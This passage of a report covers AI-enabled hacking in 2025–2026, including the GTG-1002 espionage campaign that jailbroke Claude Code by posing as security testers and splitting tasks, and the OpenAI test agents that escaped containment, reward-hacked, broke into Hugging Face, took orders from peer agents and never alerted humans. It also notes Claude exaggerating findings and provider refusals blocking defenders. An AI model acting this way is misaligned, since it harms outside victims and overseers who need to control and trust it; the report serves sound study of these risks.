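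Some accounts claim more than this evidence supports. A headline on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) suggests that OpenAI's models may have secretly planted self-copying prompts across the web. The article attributes this to the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who was relaying the opinion of an unnamed laboratory head, and cites OpenAI's report on the June training as support. *Share-Borne AI Virus* says that self-replicating injections are "no longer only a research construct", and cites the same report along with the 506 posts on Moltbook. But OpenAI's examples stayed inside a simulation, and the Moltbook count does not show that any post copied itself.

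Real worms have reached AI tools by other means. Mini Shai Hulud spread through software packages and left start-up commands in coding assistants' settings, but it copied itself using ordinary code. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) demonstrated a laboratory worm that uses its own language model to work out how to break into each new machine. The model belongs to the attacker, so the victim's computer need not have any AI on it. An assistant that never followed planted instructions would stop Morris II but would not affect either of these worms.

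## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude Code, and what followed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that intruders were using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. They used their own accounts rather than hijacking someone else's agent, and had built software around Claude that looked for weaknesses in about 30 organisations, broke into some of them and sorted the stolen data. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group, which it calls GTG-1002, worked for the Chinese state, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

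The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the group got into 10 to 20% of its targets. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and published its findings in November.

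### What Claude did and what people decided

The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to several instances of Claude, and used the results to choose the next tasks. Claude worked through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that also connects coding agents to Sentry. It mostly used free programs that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

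| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting up | Very little | Chose the target and persuaded Claude that the work was legitimate |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Listed the target's systems, login methods and possible weak points, working on several targets at once | Reviewed the findings before any active attack |
| 3. Breaking in | Found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it, tested the code and, once a person agreed, used it to get in | Approved the break-in |
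| 4. Lateral movement | Collected credentials, tried them on other systems and recorded what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and approved access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Data collection | Searched databases, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the data by its value to a spy | Decided what to take out and keep |
| 6. Documentation | Wrote a running record of the attack, so that work could resume after a break | Probably passed the access on to other teams |

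In one break-in Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Searching a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the time in these two examples was therefore between 1% and 14%.

The 80 to 90% figure is harder to interpret, because Anthropic never defines a unit of tactical work. It inferred the share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which at peak times arrived several times a second, too fast for anyone to type. The figure also covers only running an attack, not preparing one. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the software and that this was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

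Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. He also said the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. He offered these hours as evidence of who the attackers were, but they also suggest the system couldn't get far without somebody there to approve the next step.

### A jailbreak that unlocked actions

To get past Claude's refusals, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping to test a client's defences. Earlier jailbreaks had used the same kind of role play, and the Nx attacker had tried a similar story on victims' coding assistants a few weeks before.

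The lie led to actions against real companies, whereas a chatbot told the same lie would have produced only advice or code. After the jailbreak, the attacker also needed less skill than a chatbot user would have needed, because Claude read the results, corrected its mistakes and chose the next command.

A model has little chance of seeing through this lie, since genuine security testers run the same scans with the same programs. Their work is legal because the system's owner has agreed to it, and Claude couldn't check for such an agreement. The operators also hid their purpose by splitting up the work. Checking whether a password works is an ordinary request by itself, and the instance of Claude that received it didn't see the rest of the attack.

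Anthropic caught the group because its activity went on for so long. Monitoring the account over time detected a campaign that refusals had not stopped, but only after several intrusions had succeeded.

### Objections to Anthropic's account

Security researchers complained most about missing technical detail. Reports on intrusions normally include indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' internet addresses or traces of their programs, which other organisations can search for on their own systems. Anthropic published none. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that security products could already detect them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had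 shared indicators privately with technology firms and other organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had actually sped up, compared with ordinary hacking tools, and how often people had to step in.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since it sells the product whose abilities it was describing and urges defenders to use AI. But it was also admitting that spies had fooled its product and used it to steal from other companies. Its commercial interest is a good reason to want outside evidence, but it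 doesn't show that Anthropic invented the campaign.

The attribution to China is harder for outsiders to assess than the description of the methods. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in it. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and said he couldn't disclose everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose maker watches for abuse. She suggested that the group wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. The group may also have chosen Claude because it was better at the work than the alternatives.

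Anthropic concedes several of the critics' points. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results carefully. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and Murray suggests it may explain why so few intrusions succeeded. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only what attackers do with Claude and that the group relied on existing tools.

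These concessions fit poorly with Anthropic's description of an attack "largely executed without human intervention". People chose the targets, checked the findings and approved each escalation. The campaign was autonomous in the narrower sense that Claude could work for hours between human decisions.

### What 832 banned accounts show

GTG-1002 was an extreme case. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a wider group of attackers, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The team chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample was not random. They summarised what each account had done, identified the techniques and matched them to entries in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The American research organisation MITRE maintains the catalogue, and security teams use it as a common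 vocabulary. The team recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories, from reconnaissance to the final damage.

| What attackers used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
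| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so most of these attackers had an agent available. But they mainly used it to program their tools, and few let it move through a victim's network as GTG-1002 had.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding together scores for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. With addition, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. The score measures how much concern an account deserves, not how likely its attacks are to succeed.

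The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also found more direct signs of a change. Attackers used Claude more often to list the accounts on a system they had entered, and less often to write malware or phishing messages.

Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account, though this may partly reflect the scoring method, which gives higher scores when the model contributes more to the harm. Technical skill and the number of techniques were much weaker markers. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with only 30 techniques, while several accounts rated low-risk used more.

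That result led the team to a gap in ATT&CK. The catalogue had an entry for each of the 13,873 observations, but none for a model that decides what to do next or links a series of steps without a person. An analyst who described GTG-1002 with it would have produced an ordinary list of scans, stolen passwords and copied files. Anthropic is discussing new categories with MITRE.

### The method spreads

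Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic concludes that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including state spies, criminals and lone activists. One reason is that anyone can now download attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which provide much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build. This makes what Klein called the hardest part of the 2025 campaign much easier.

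This conclusion covers only the cases Anthropic selected as its most notable, which the company says are not typical, so it doesn't mean that most attackers work this way. Anthropic did answer one of the earlier complaints by publishing indicators of compromise for many of the cases.

A skilled Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used AI agents to keep its malware from being detected. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group. GTG-20006 attacked government, military and diplomatic targets, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole technology from makers of drone components. Its agents checked whether security products had started to recognise its malware, and when one did, they rewrote the malware and retested it until nothing detected it. Defenders could once force a group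 to spend time replacing its malware by learning to recognise it, and this automation removes much of that advantage.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the group hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or scans. The confirmed thefts are still serious, including email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

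Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials that programmers had left inside. Another took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. In a third case, the intruders used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The group that used a token from the Nx attack had needed nearly three days to gain that much control, although the two companies' defences may have differed.

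Anthropic cautions that people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. It adds that an autonomous attack isn't necessarily more harmful, since a person directed every step of several of the worst intrusions. The techniques were familiar ones, such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched flaws. Agents mainly reduce the labour, which makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that attackers would previously have ignored.

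None of these hacking cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, which have additional safeguards. This is consistent with tests in which Fable 5 was hard to jailbreak. But the attackers used the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so strong safeguards on the most capable models did not prevent these attacks.

### What Google and Sophos observed

Google has tracked attackers' use of Gemini and other models since January 2025, and its reports describe a similar change. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, says state-backed groups at first used Gemini for translation, research and help with ordinary code. Some attackers copied public jailbreak prompts to ask for ransomware, but failed. In August 2025 a China-linked attacker tried a more plausible pretext, claiming to be in a capture-the-flag contest, in which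 players legally break into practice systems.

By then some malware was querying models while it ran. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine that queried a model for the commands it needed to steal documents. It was the first malware that Google had seen query a model in a real operation. A later Android program, PROMPTSPY, gave the model more control. It sent Gemini a description of what was on the phone's screen, and Gemini returned the next place to tap, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May. The malware's built-in prompt used another small jailbreak, a harmless-sounding role for Gemini, to unlock actions.

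The same Google report describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google had no record of the criminals' conversations with a model, but inferred that they had used one from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google warned the software's maker and may have prevented that.

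Attackers then began to automate more of their work. CyberInsider reports that, according to Google, one criminal used several cooperating agents to build and launch a large credential theft in under six hours. In November 2026 Google announced that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out the first fully automated cyberattack, using a system called exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one framework exploited, without human input, flaws that already had patches. An agent of this kind reads a software update, works out which flaw it fixes, and attacks organisations that haven't installed it.

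"Fully automated" seems to describe the execution of these attacks and not the decision to launch them. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was different, because no person ordered it. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, reports that Google places current attacks at its "Stage 5", in which models carry out several phases of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google also found that the tools work quickly but leave obvious traces. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, said that they don't depend on groundbreaking methods and mainly exploit unrepaired flaws faster and on a larger scale. Defenders therefore have less time to install updates.

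Sophos (2026), a security company that investigates thousands of incidents a year, reaches much the same conclusion from the victims' side. It describes an operator whose agents developed more than 70 ways of evading security software, improving them with each round of testing. The operator later used these methods to steal data and deploy ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Sophos had seen the methods before, but the agents had reduced weeks of testing to days. Attackers still have to get in, move around and take data out, and defenders can detect signs of each step.

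### Stolen access to models

Attackers who run agents use models heavily, which costs money, and the provider can close their accounts, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002's. Many attackers now avoid both problems by stealing someone else's access. They usually steal an API key, a credential that lets a company's software use a model, with the use billed to the company. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell the key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name.

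The ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from organisations they had broken into and used them for their own work. One key powered attacks on other organisations for about three weeks. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks, and breached at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the real owners.

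A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 used prompt injection to steal credentials, including keys for several providers' models, from an AI system that an AI company used for automated testing. He then used those keys to run agents that attacked other targets. He tried the same prompt injection approach on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. He said he wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, but he never did.

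In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent designed to run entirely on stolen access to other people's models, a kind of theft that security researchers call "LLMjacking". Symantec captured the agent's full instructions when the agent tried to use the company's honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 actions without asking a person. It was meant to scan the internet for vulnerable systems, break into them, steal credentials and install software that earns cryptocurrency for the attacker.

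The honeypot never ran the agent's tools, so the finding shows what the operators intended but not how well the agent worked. Symantec sees a shift from tricking public chatbots to building models into attack software. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the operators still needed a jailbreak to make full use of the computing power they had stolen. The captured instructions tried to override commercial models' safeguards by presenting credential theft as normal software development.

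Some intruders set up AI services inside a victim's cloud account. In a Google case described by IT Brief Australia, someone got in with an exposed GitHub token, switched on the company's AI services and requested more graphics processors. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that hackers whom Google links to China have also installed open models on compromised cloud systems. China's embassy rejected the allegations. An open model runs without its developer's involvement, so the developer can't notice a suspicious pattern or close an account. The monitoring that stopped GTG-1002 would therefore not work against such an attacker, and the victim or the cloud company would have to notice the intrusion.

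Unit 42 investigated an intrusion in which specialised agents did the work while a person set the goals and made the important decisions. The intruder used stolen cloud keys to run later stages of the attack through the victim's own AI services. The intruder also tried to add a backdoor to the code that set up the victim's cloud systems, but ordinary restrictions on who could change that code stopped the attempt.

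## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: an attack that no person ordered

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI said the system was its own. Hundreds of agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests had attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find answers or clues that would help them pass. In the espionage campaign run with Claude Code, people had chosen the targets and approved each break-in, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face. OpenAI staff did not connect the attack with the company's own agents until a week after it ended.

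### A test with impossible tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent must use the flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It did not intend them to attack anything outside the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that each agent was instructed to use only the flaw named in its task and warned that other methods would fail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI let the three investigate the incident on its premises.

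The team attributes about 95% of the agents involved to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with safeguards on. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with difficult work and to collaborate with other agents.

Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, there were 198 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had also given some agents far more computing time than its customers can use, so an agent with an impossible task could spend days looking for another way to pass.

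### Ten weeks from the first note to the announcement

The agents got out of the test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI's report shows that similar behaviour had begun two months earlier, during training.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave one another notes in a shared internal service and reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this late in the month. |
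| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents scanning OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run. On-call staff decide not to stop the run. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' heavy use makes the shared service fail. OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator control of it, rebuilds it and resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet again, set up a new message board and find 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online. |
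| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion and shuts them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems leads the company to connect them with the breach. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

The responders in June had seen agents using the shared service as a message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed. They therefore treated the outage as a security fault and missed what it revealed about the agents' behaviour. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, says they "should" have.

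OpenAI found out almost by accident. On 17 July, as a worried customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data. The alert two days later came from a different attack, in which agents had broken into OpenAI's own cloud systems. They read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach.

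### What the agents reached

An agent first ran its own command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters, groups of machines that together run a company's services. By the end of the breach, they had run code on 41 production servers.

Hugging Face later published a detailed reconstruction, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute. Hugging Face recovered them mainly from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, so the true total may be higher. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' own records, counted about 700 agents that took part, although the reconstruction refers throughout to "the agent".

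The agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. Hugging Face found that they had also opened five customer datasets, which appeared to contain tasks and solutions for ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. It found no other customer content that they had opened. The agents placed some private data in public datasets on Hugging Face's own site for one another to collect. OpenAI's customers lost nothing.

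Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or software packages that other people download. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but nobody accepted the change. Someone who wanted to harm Hugging Face's users could have tried to use the same access for a supply-chain attack like the one on Nx.

The agents also broke into a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

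The attack faded partly through luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including those that had been coordinating the rest. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process ended their runs. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Hacking for a better mark

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) said the same in its first announcement, calling the models "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. The independent review found that most of the agents instead attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's scoring program worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the review, reports that within four hours of the first message on the new board, agents had found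 a way to work out the flags for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag.

The team examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly looking for information about the scoring, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. These numbers are rough because an AI model sorted the agents and the team did not have time to check the results closely.

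The agents were also wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the program checked only the flag. An agent could have submitted the string it had worked out on the first evening and passed, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve any agent's score.

No single agent could have got so far alone. About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. When one found a working credential or a flaw, it posted the discovery and others built on it. Some took charge of particular jobs, and a few assigned work to the rest. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, often without a clear idea of how doing so would help with their own tasks. OpenAI thinks the agents cooperated because it had rewarded agents in training for working together through an approved tool.

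Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that it was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few withdrew. Others were inconsistent about what they objected to. When an agent proposed politely emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, the agent that had found the first way into Hugging Face vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the email was never sent. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

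OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to rewards during training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the exercise, copied the original and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI reviewed one training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents probed their surroundings for such flaws increasingly often as training went on.

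The independent review also has limits. Three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to work through, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for most of the reading, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI did not pay them, but it chose the dates they could cover and could remove confidential material. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how deeply the agents got into Hugging Face, so the account of the damage comes from the two companies.

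### No malicious user and no planted instruction

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it wondered whether the intruder was using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open model. In both cases, the company assumed that a person wanted to break in, which was reasonable because people had directed earlier attacks such as the espionage campaign.

The agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, but by means it had ruled out. The users were researchers running a routine test. They did not need a jailbreak, because they were allowed to reduce the model's refusals, and they had not asked for an attack on another company. The breach doesn't fit indirect prompt injection either, because nobody had hidden an instruction in a web page or email, and the agents were not serving an outsider.

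As in prompt injection, the agents didn't reliably check who had the right to give them orders. OpenAI describes one agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its task did not cover this. Another agent, which had no more authority than the first, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI says it is now training models to distrust such instructions. That training might have kept some agents out of the attack, but it would not have stopped the ones that began it, because they acted on their own initiative.

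It hardly mattered to Hugging Face that no person had ordered the attack. The company still had to detect an intruder that was using exposed credentials and software flaws to get in, lock it out and replace the credentials. The lack of a human attacker mattered more to OpenAI, which was running the agents. A search for malicious customers or suspicious web pages would have found nothing, so OpenAI had to watch what its agents were doing while they worked on a task it had set.

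### Refusals that stopped the defenders

Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and then to investigate it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first sent the attack records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. With it, the team reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the days it would normally have expected. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

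The attackers were American models with their refusals turned down, most of them running on OpenAI's unreleased research model. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security," he wrote, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Hugging Face instead said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models, and advised other companies to have a model of their own ready before an attack. It drew this milder conclusion even though its business is built on open models and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has long opposed restrictions on them.

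Refusals depend on the content of a request, and an attack command looks the same in an investigator's log as in an attacker's plan. The GTG-1002 spies had exploited this by posing as security testers. Hugging Face was a real defender but had no quick way to prove it. Providers can reduce the problem by checking customers' identities in advance. OpenAI does this through a programme that gives approved security teams wider access to its models. It admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the attack.

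After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models have. In some set-ups, agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, and it knew by then what behaviour to look for. Still, the results suggest that telling a model where to stop can be an effective safeguard even when its task is hacking. The test would have been pointless if the model had refused to help with any hacking.

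### New kind of incident or badly built test

OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented" in July and a "warning shot" in August. In its technical report, OpenAI says this was the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and tells other companies to expect criminals to use such groups deliberately.

Many security specialists were less impressed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the escape "a classic containment failure" and points out that exposed credentials and unpatched flaws are ordinary ways to break in. It warns that a story about a dangerously powerful model advertises the model and advises readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborates it. Ross McKerchar, a security chief at Sophos, likewise saw "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

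The suspicion of marketing now looks weak. Hugging Face had detected the attack and reported it to the police before OpenAI came forward, and the METR and Redwood team later read the agents' records themselves. OpenAI's report also describes ignored alerts and a break-in at OpenAI itself, which reflect badly on the company.

The complaint about containment is much stronger, and the best evidence for it comes from OpenAI. The company had software that reads agents' reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard said that the test appeared to be neither well isolated nor well monitored, and what has been published since supports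 him.

Poor containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says in the same article that the system had not "gone rogue", because it did what it was asked to do. The review's account counts against this, because the agents were told to use one particular flaw and broke into another company instead. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" if it means that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying that the models had developed malicious aims.

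Joshua Saxe, a former AI security specialist at Meta, reconciles the two views most convincingly. He says AI companies had run tests like this for years, but the models had become more capable. A test environment with the same faults would have been harmless when models could not find and combine unknown flaws. OpenAI's engineers made mistakes that other engineers had probably made before, but by then such mistakes had begun to cause harm.

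On this reading, the practical question is whether better isolation will be enough to prevent another breach. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt it, because the agents being isolated will also keep improving. METR had already recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Most people would not call all of these attacks, but they make it harder to treat the July breach as a freak accident. Cotra, giving her personal opinion in Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

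Legal responsibility is also unsettled. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control. But Robert Morris released his program on purpose. The law generally requires that someone knowingly or intentionally entered a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended for an agent to enter Hugging Face's systems. A case based on carelessness would be easier to argue. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have told it to preserve documents.

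### The German wiki

On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also taken over DseWiki, a small German wiki for programmers. Starting in May, agents had used its pages to pass messages, including answers to a timed test. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) reports 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months, while The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports more than 15,000 over two months.

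The site was open to everyone, so the agents did not need to break in, and this was closer to vandalism than to hacking. They overran the site and harmed the volunteers behind it, who had nothing to do with AI testing. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known for weeks and said nothing in public. OpenAI now describes the episode as a misalignment incident, meaning that the agents did not behave as their developers wanted.

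Within days of the first report, outside volunteers found other sites that the agents had used. Andrew Yoon of the Californian nonprofit CivAI counted 18 that they had used between May and July, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The speed of these discoveries suggests that OpenAI's public account of its agents' activity was far from complete.

### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three in which Claude had unintentionally broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. The earliest break-in was in April, three months before the Hugging Face breach, and none of the three involved models acting as a group.

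These cases fit the containment explanation better than OpenAI's does. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it, had misunderstood each other and left the environment connected to the internet, so Claude didn't have to escape. In each case, the researchers had also ordered Claude to break into a machine in a fictional scenario. It attacked real machines instead, with simple methods such as guessing weak passwords, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

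Anthropic later recreated one of the incidents in a simulation. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at what the company calls "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The experiment was meant to study the danger of a model mistaking a real target for a simulated one, but it doesn't show whether these models would hold back if the target were real.

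### The European Commission steps in

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that its AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three incidents. The Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

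Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations to open that month, though Faisal (2026) adds in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the decision may slip into January. The investigations would be the first cases under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which allow fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

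The Act may not apply. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute its reach, and some argue that a research exemption covers this kind of testing. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell, and it did its damage during laboratory testing. If the exemption covers it, the Act's rules would protect Europeans from a model only once a company puts it on the market.

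## How often agents are hijacked in tests and on the open web

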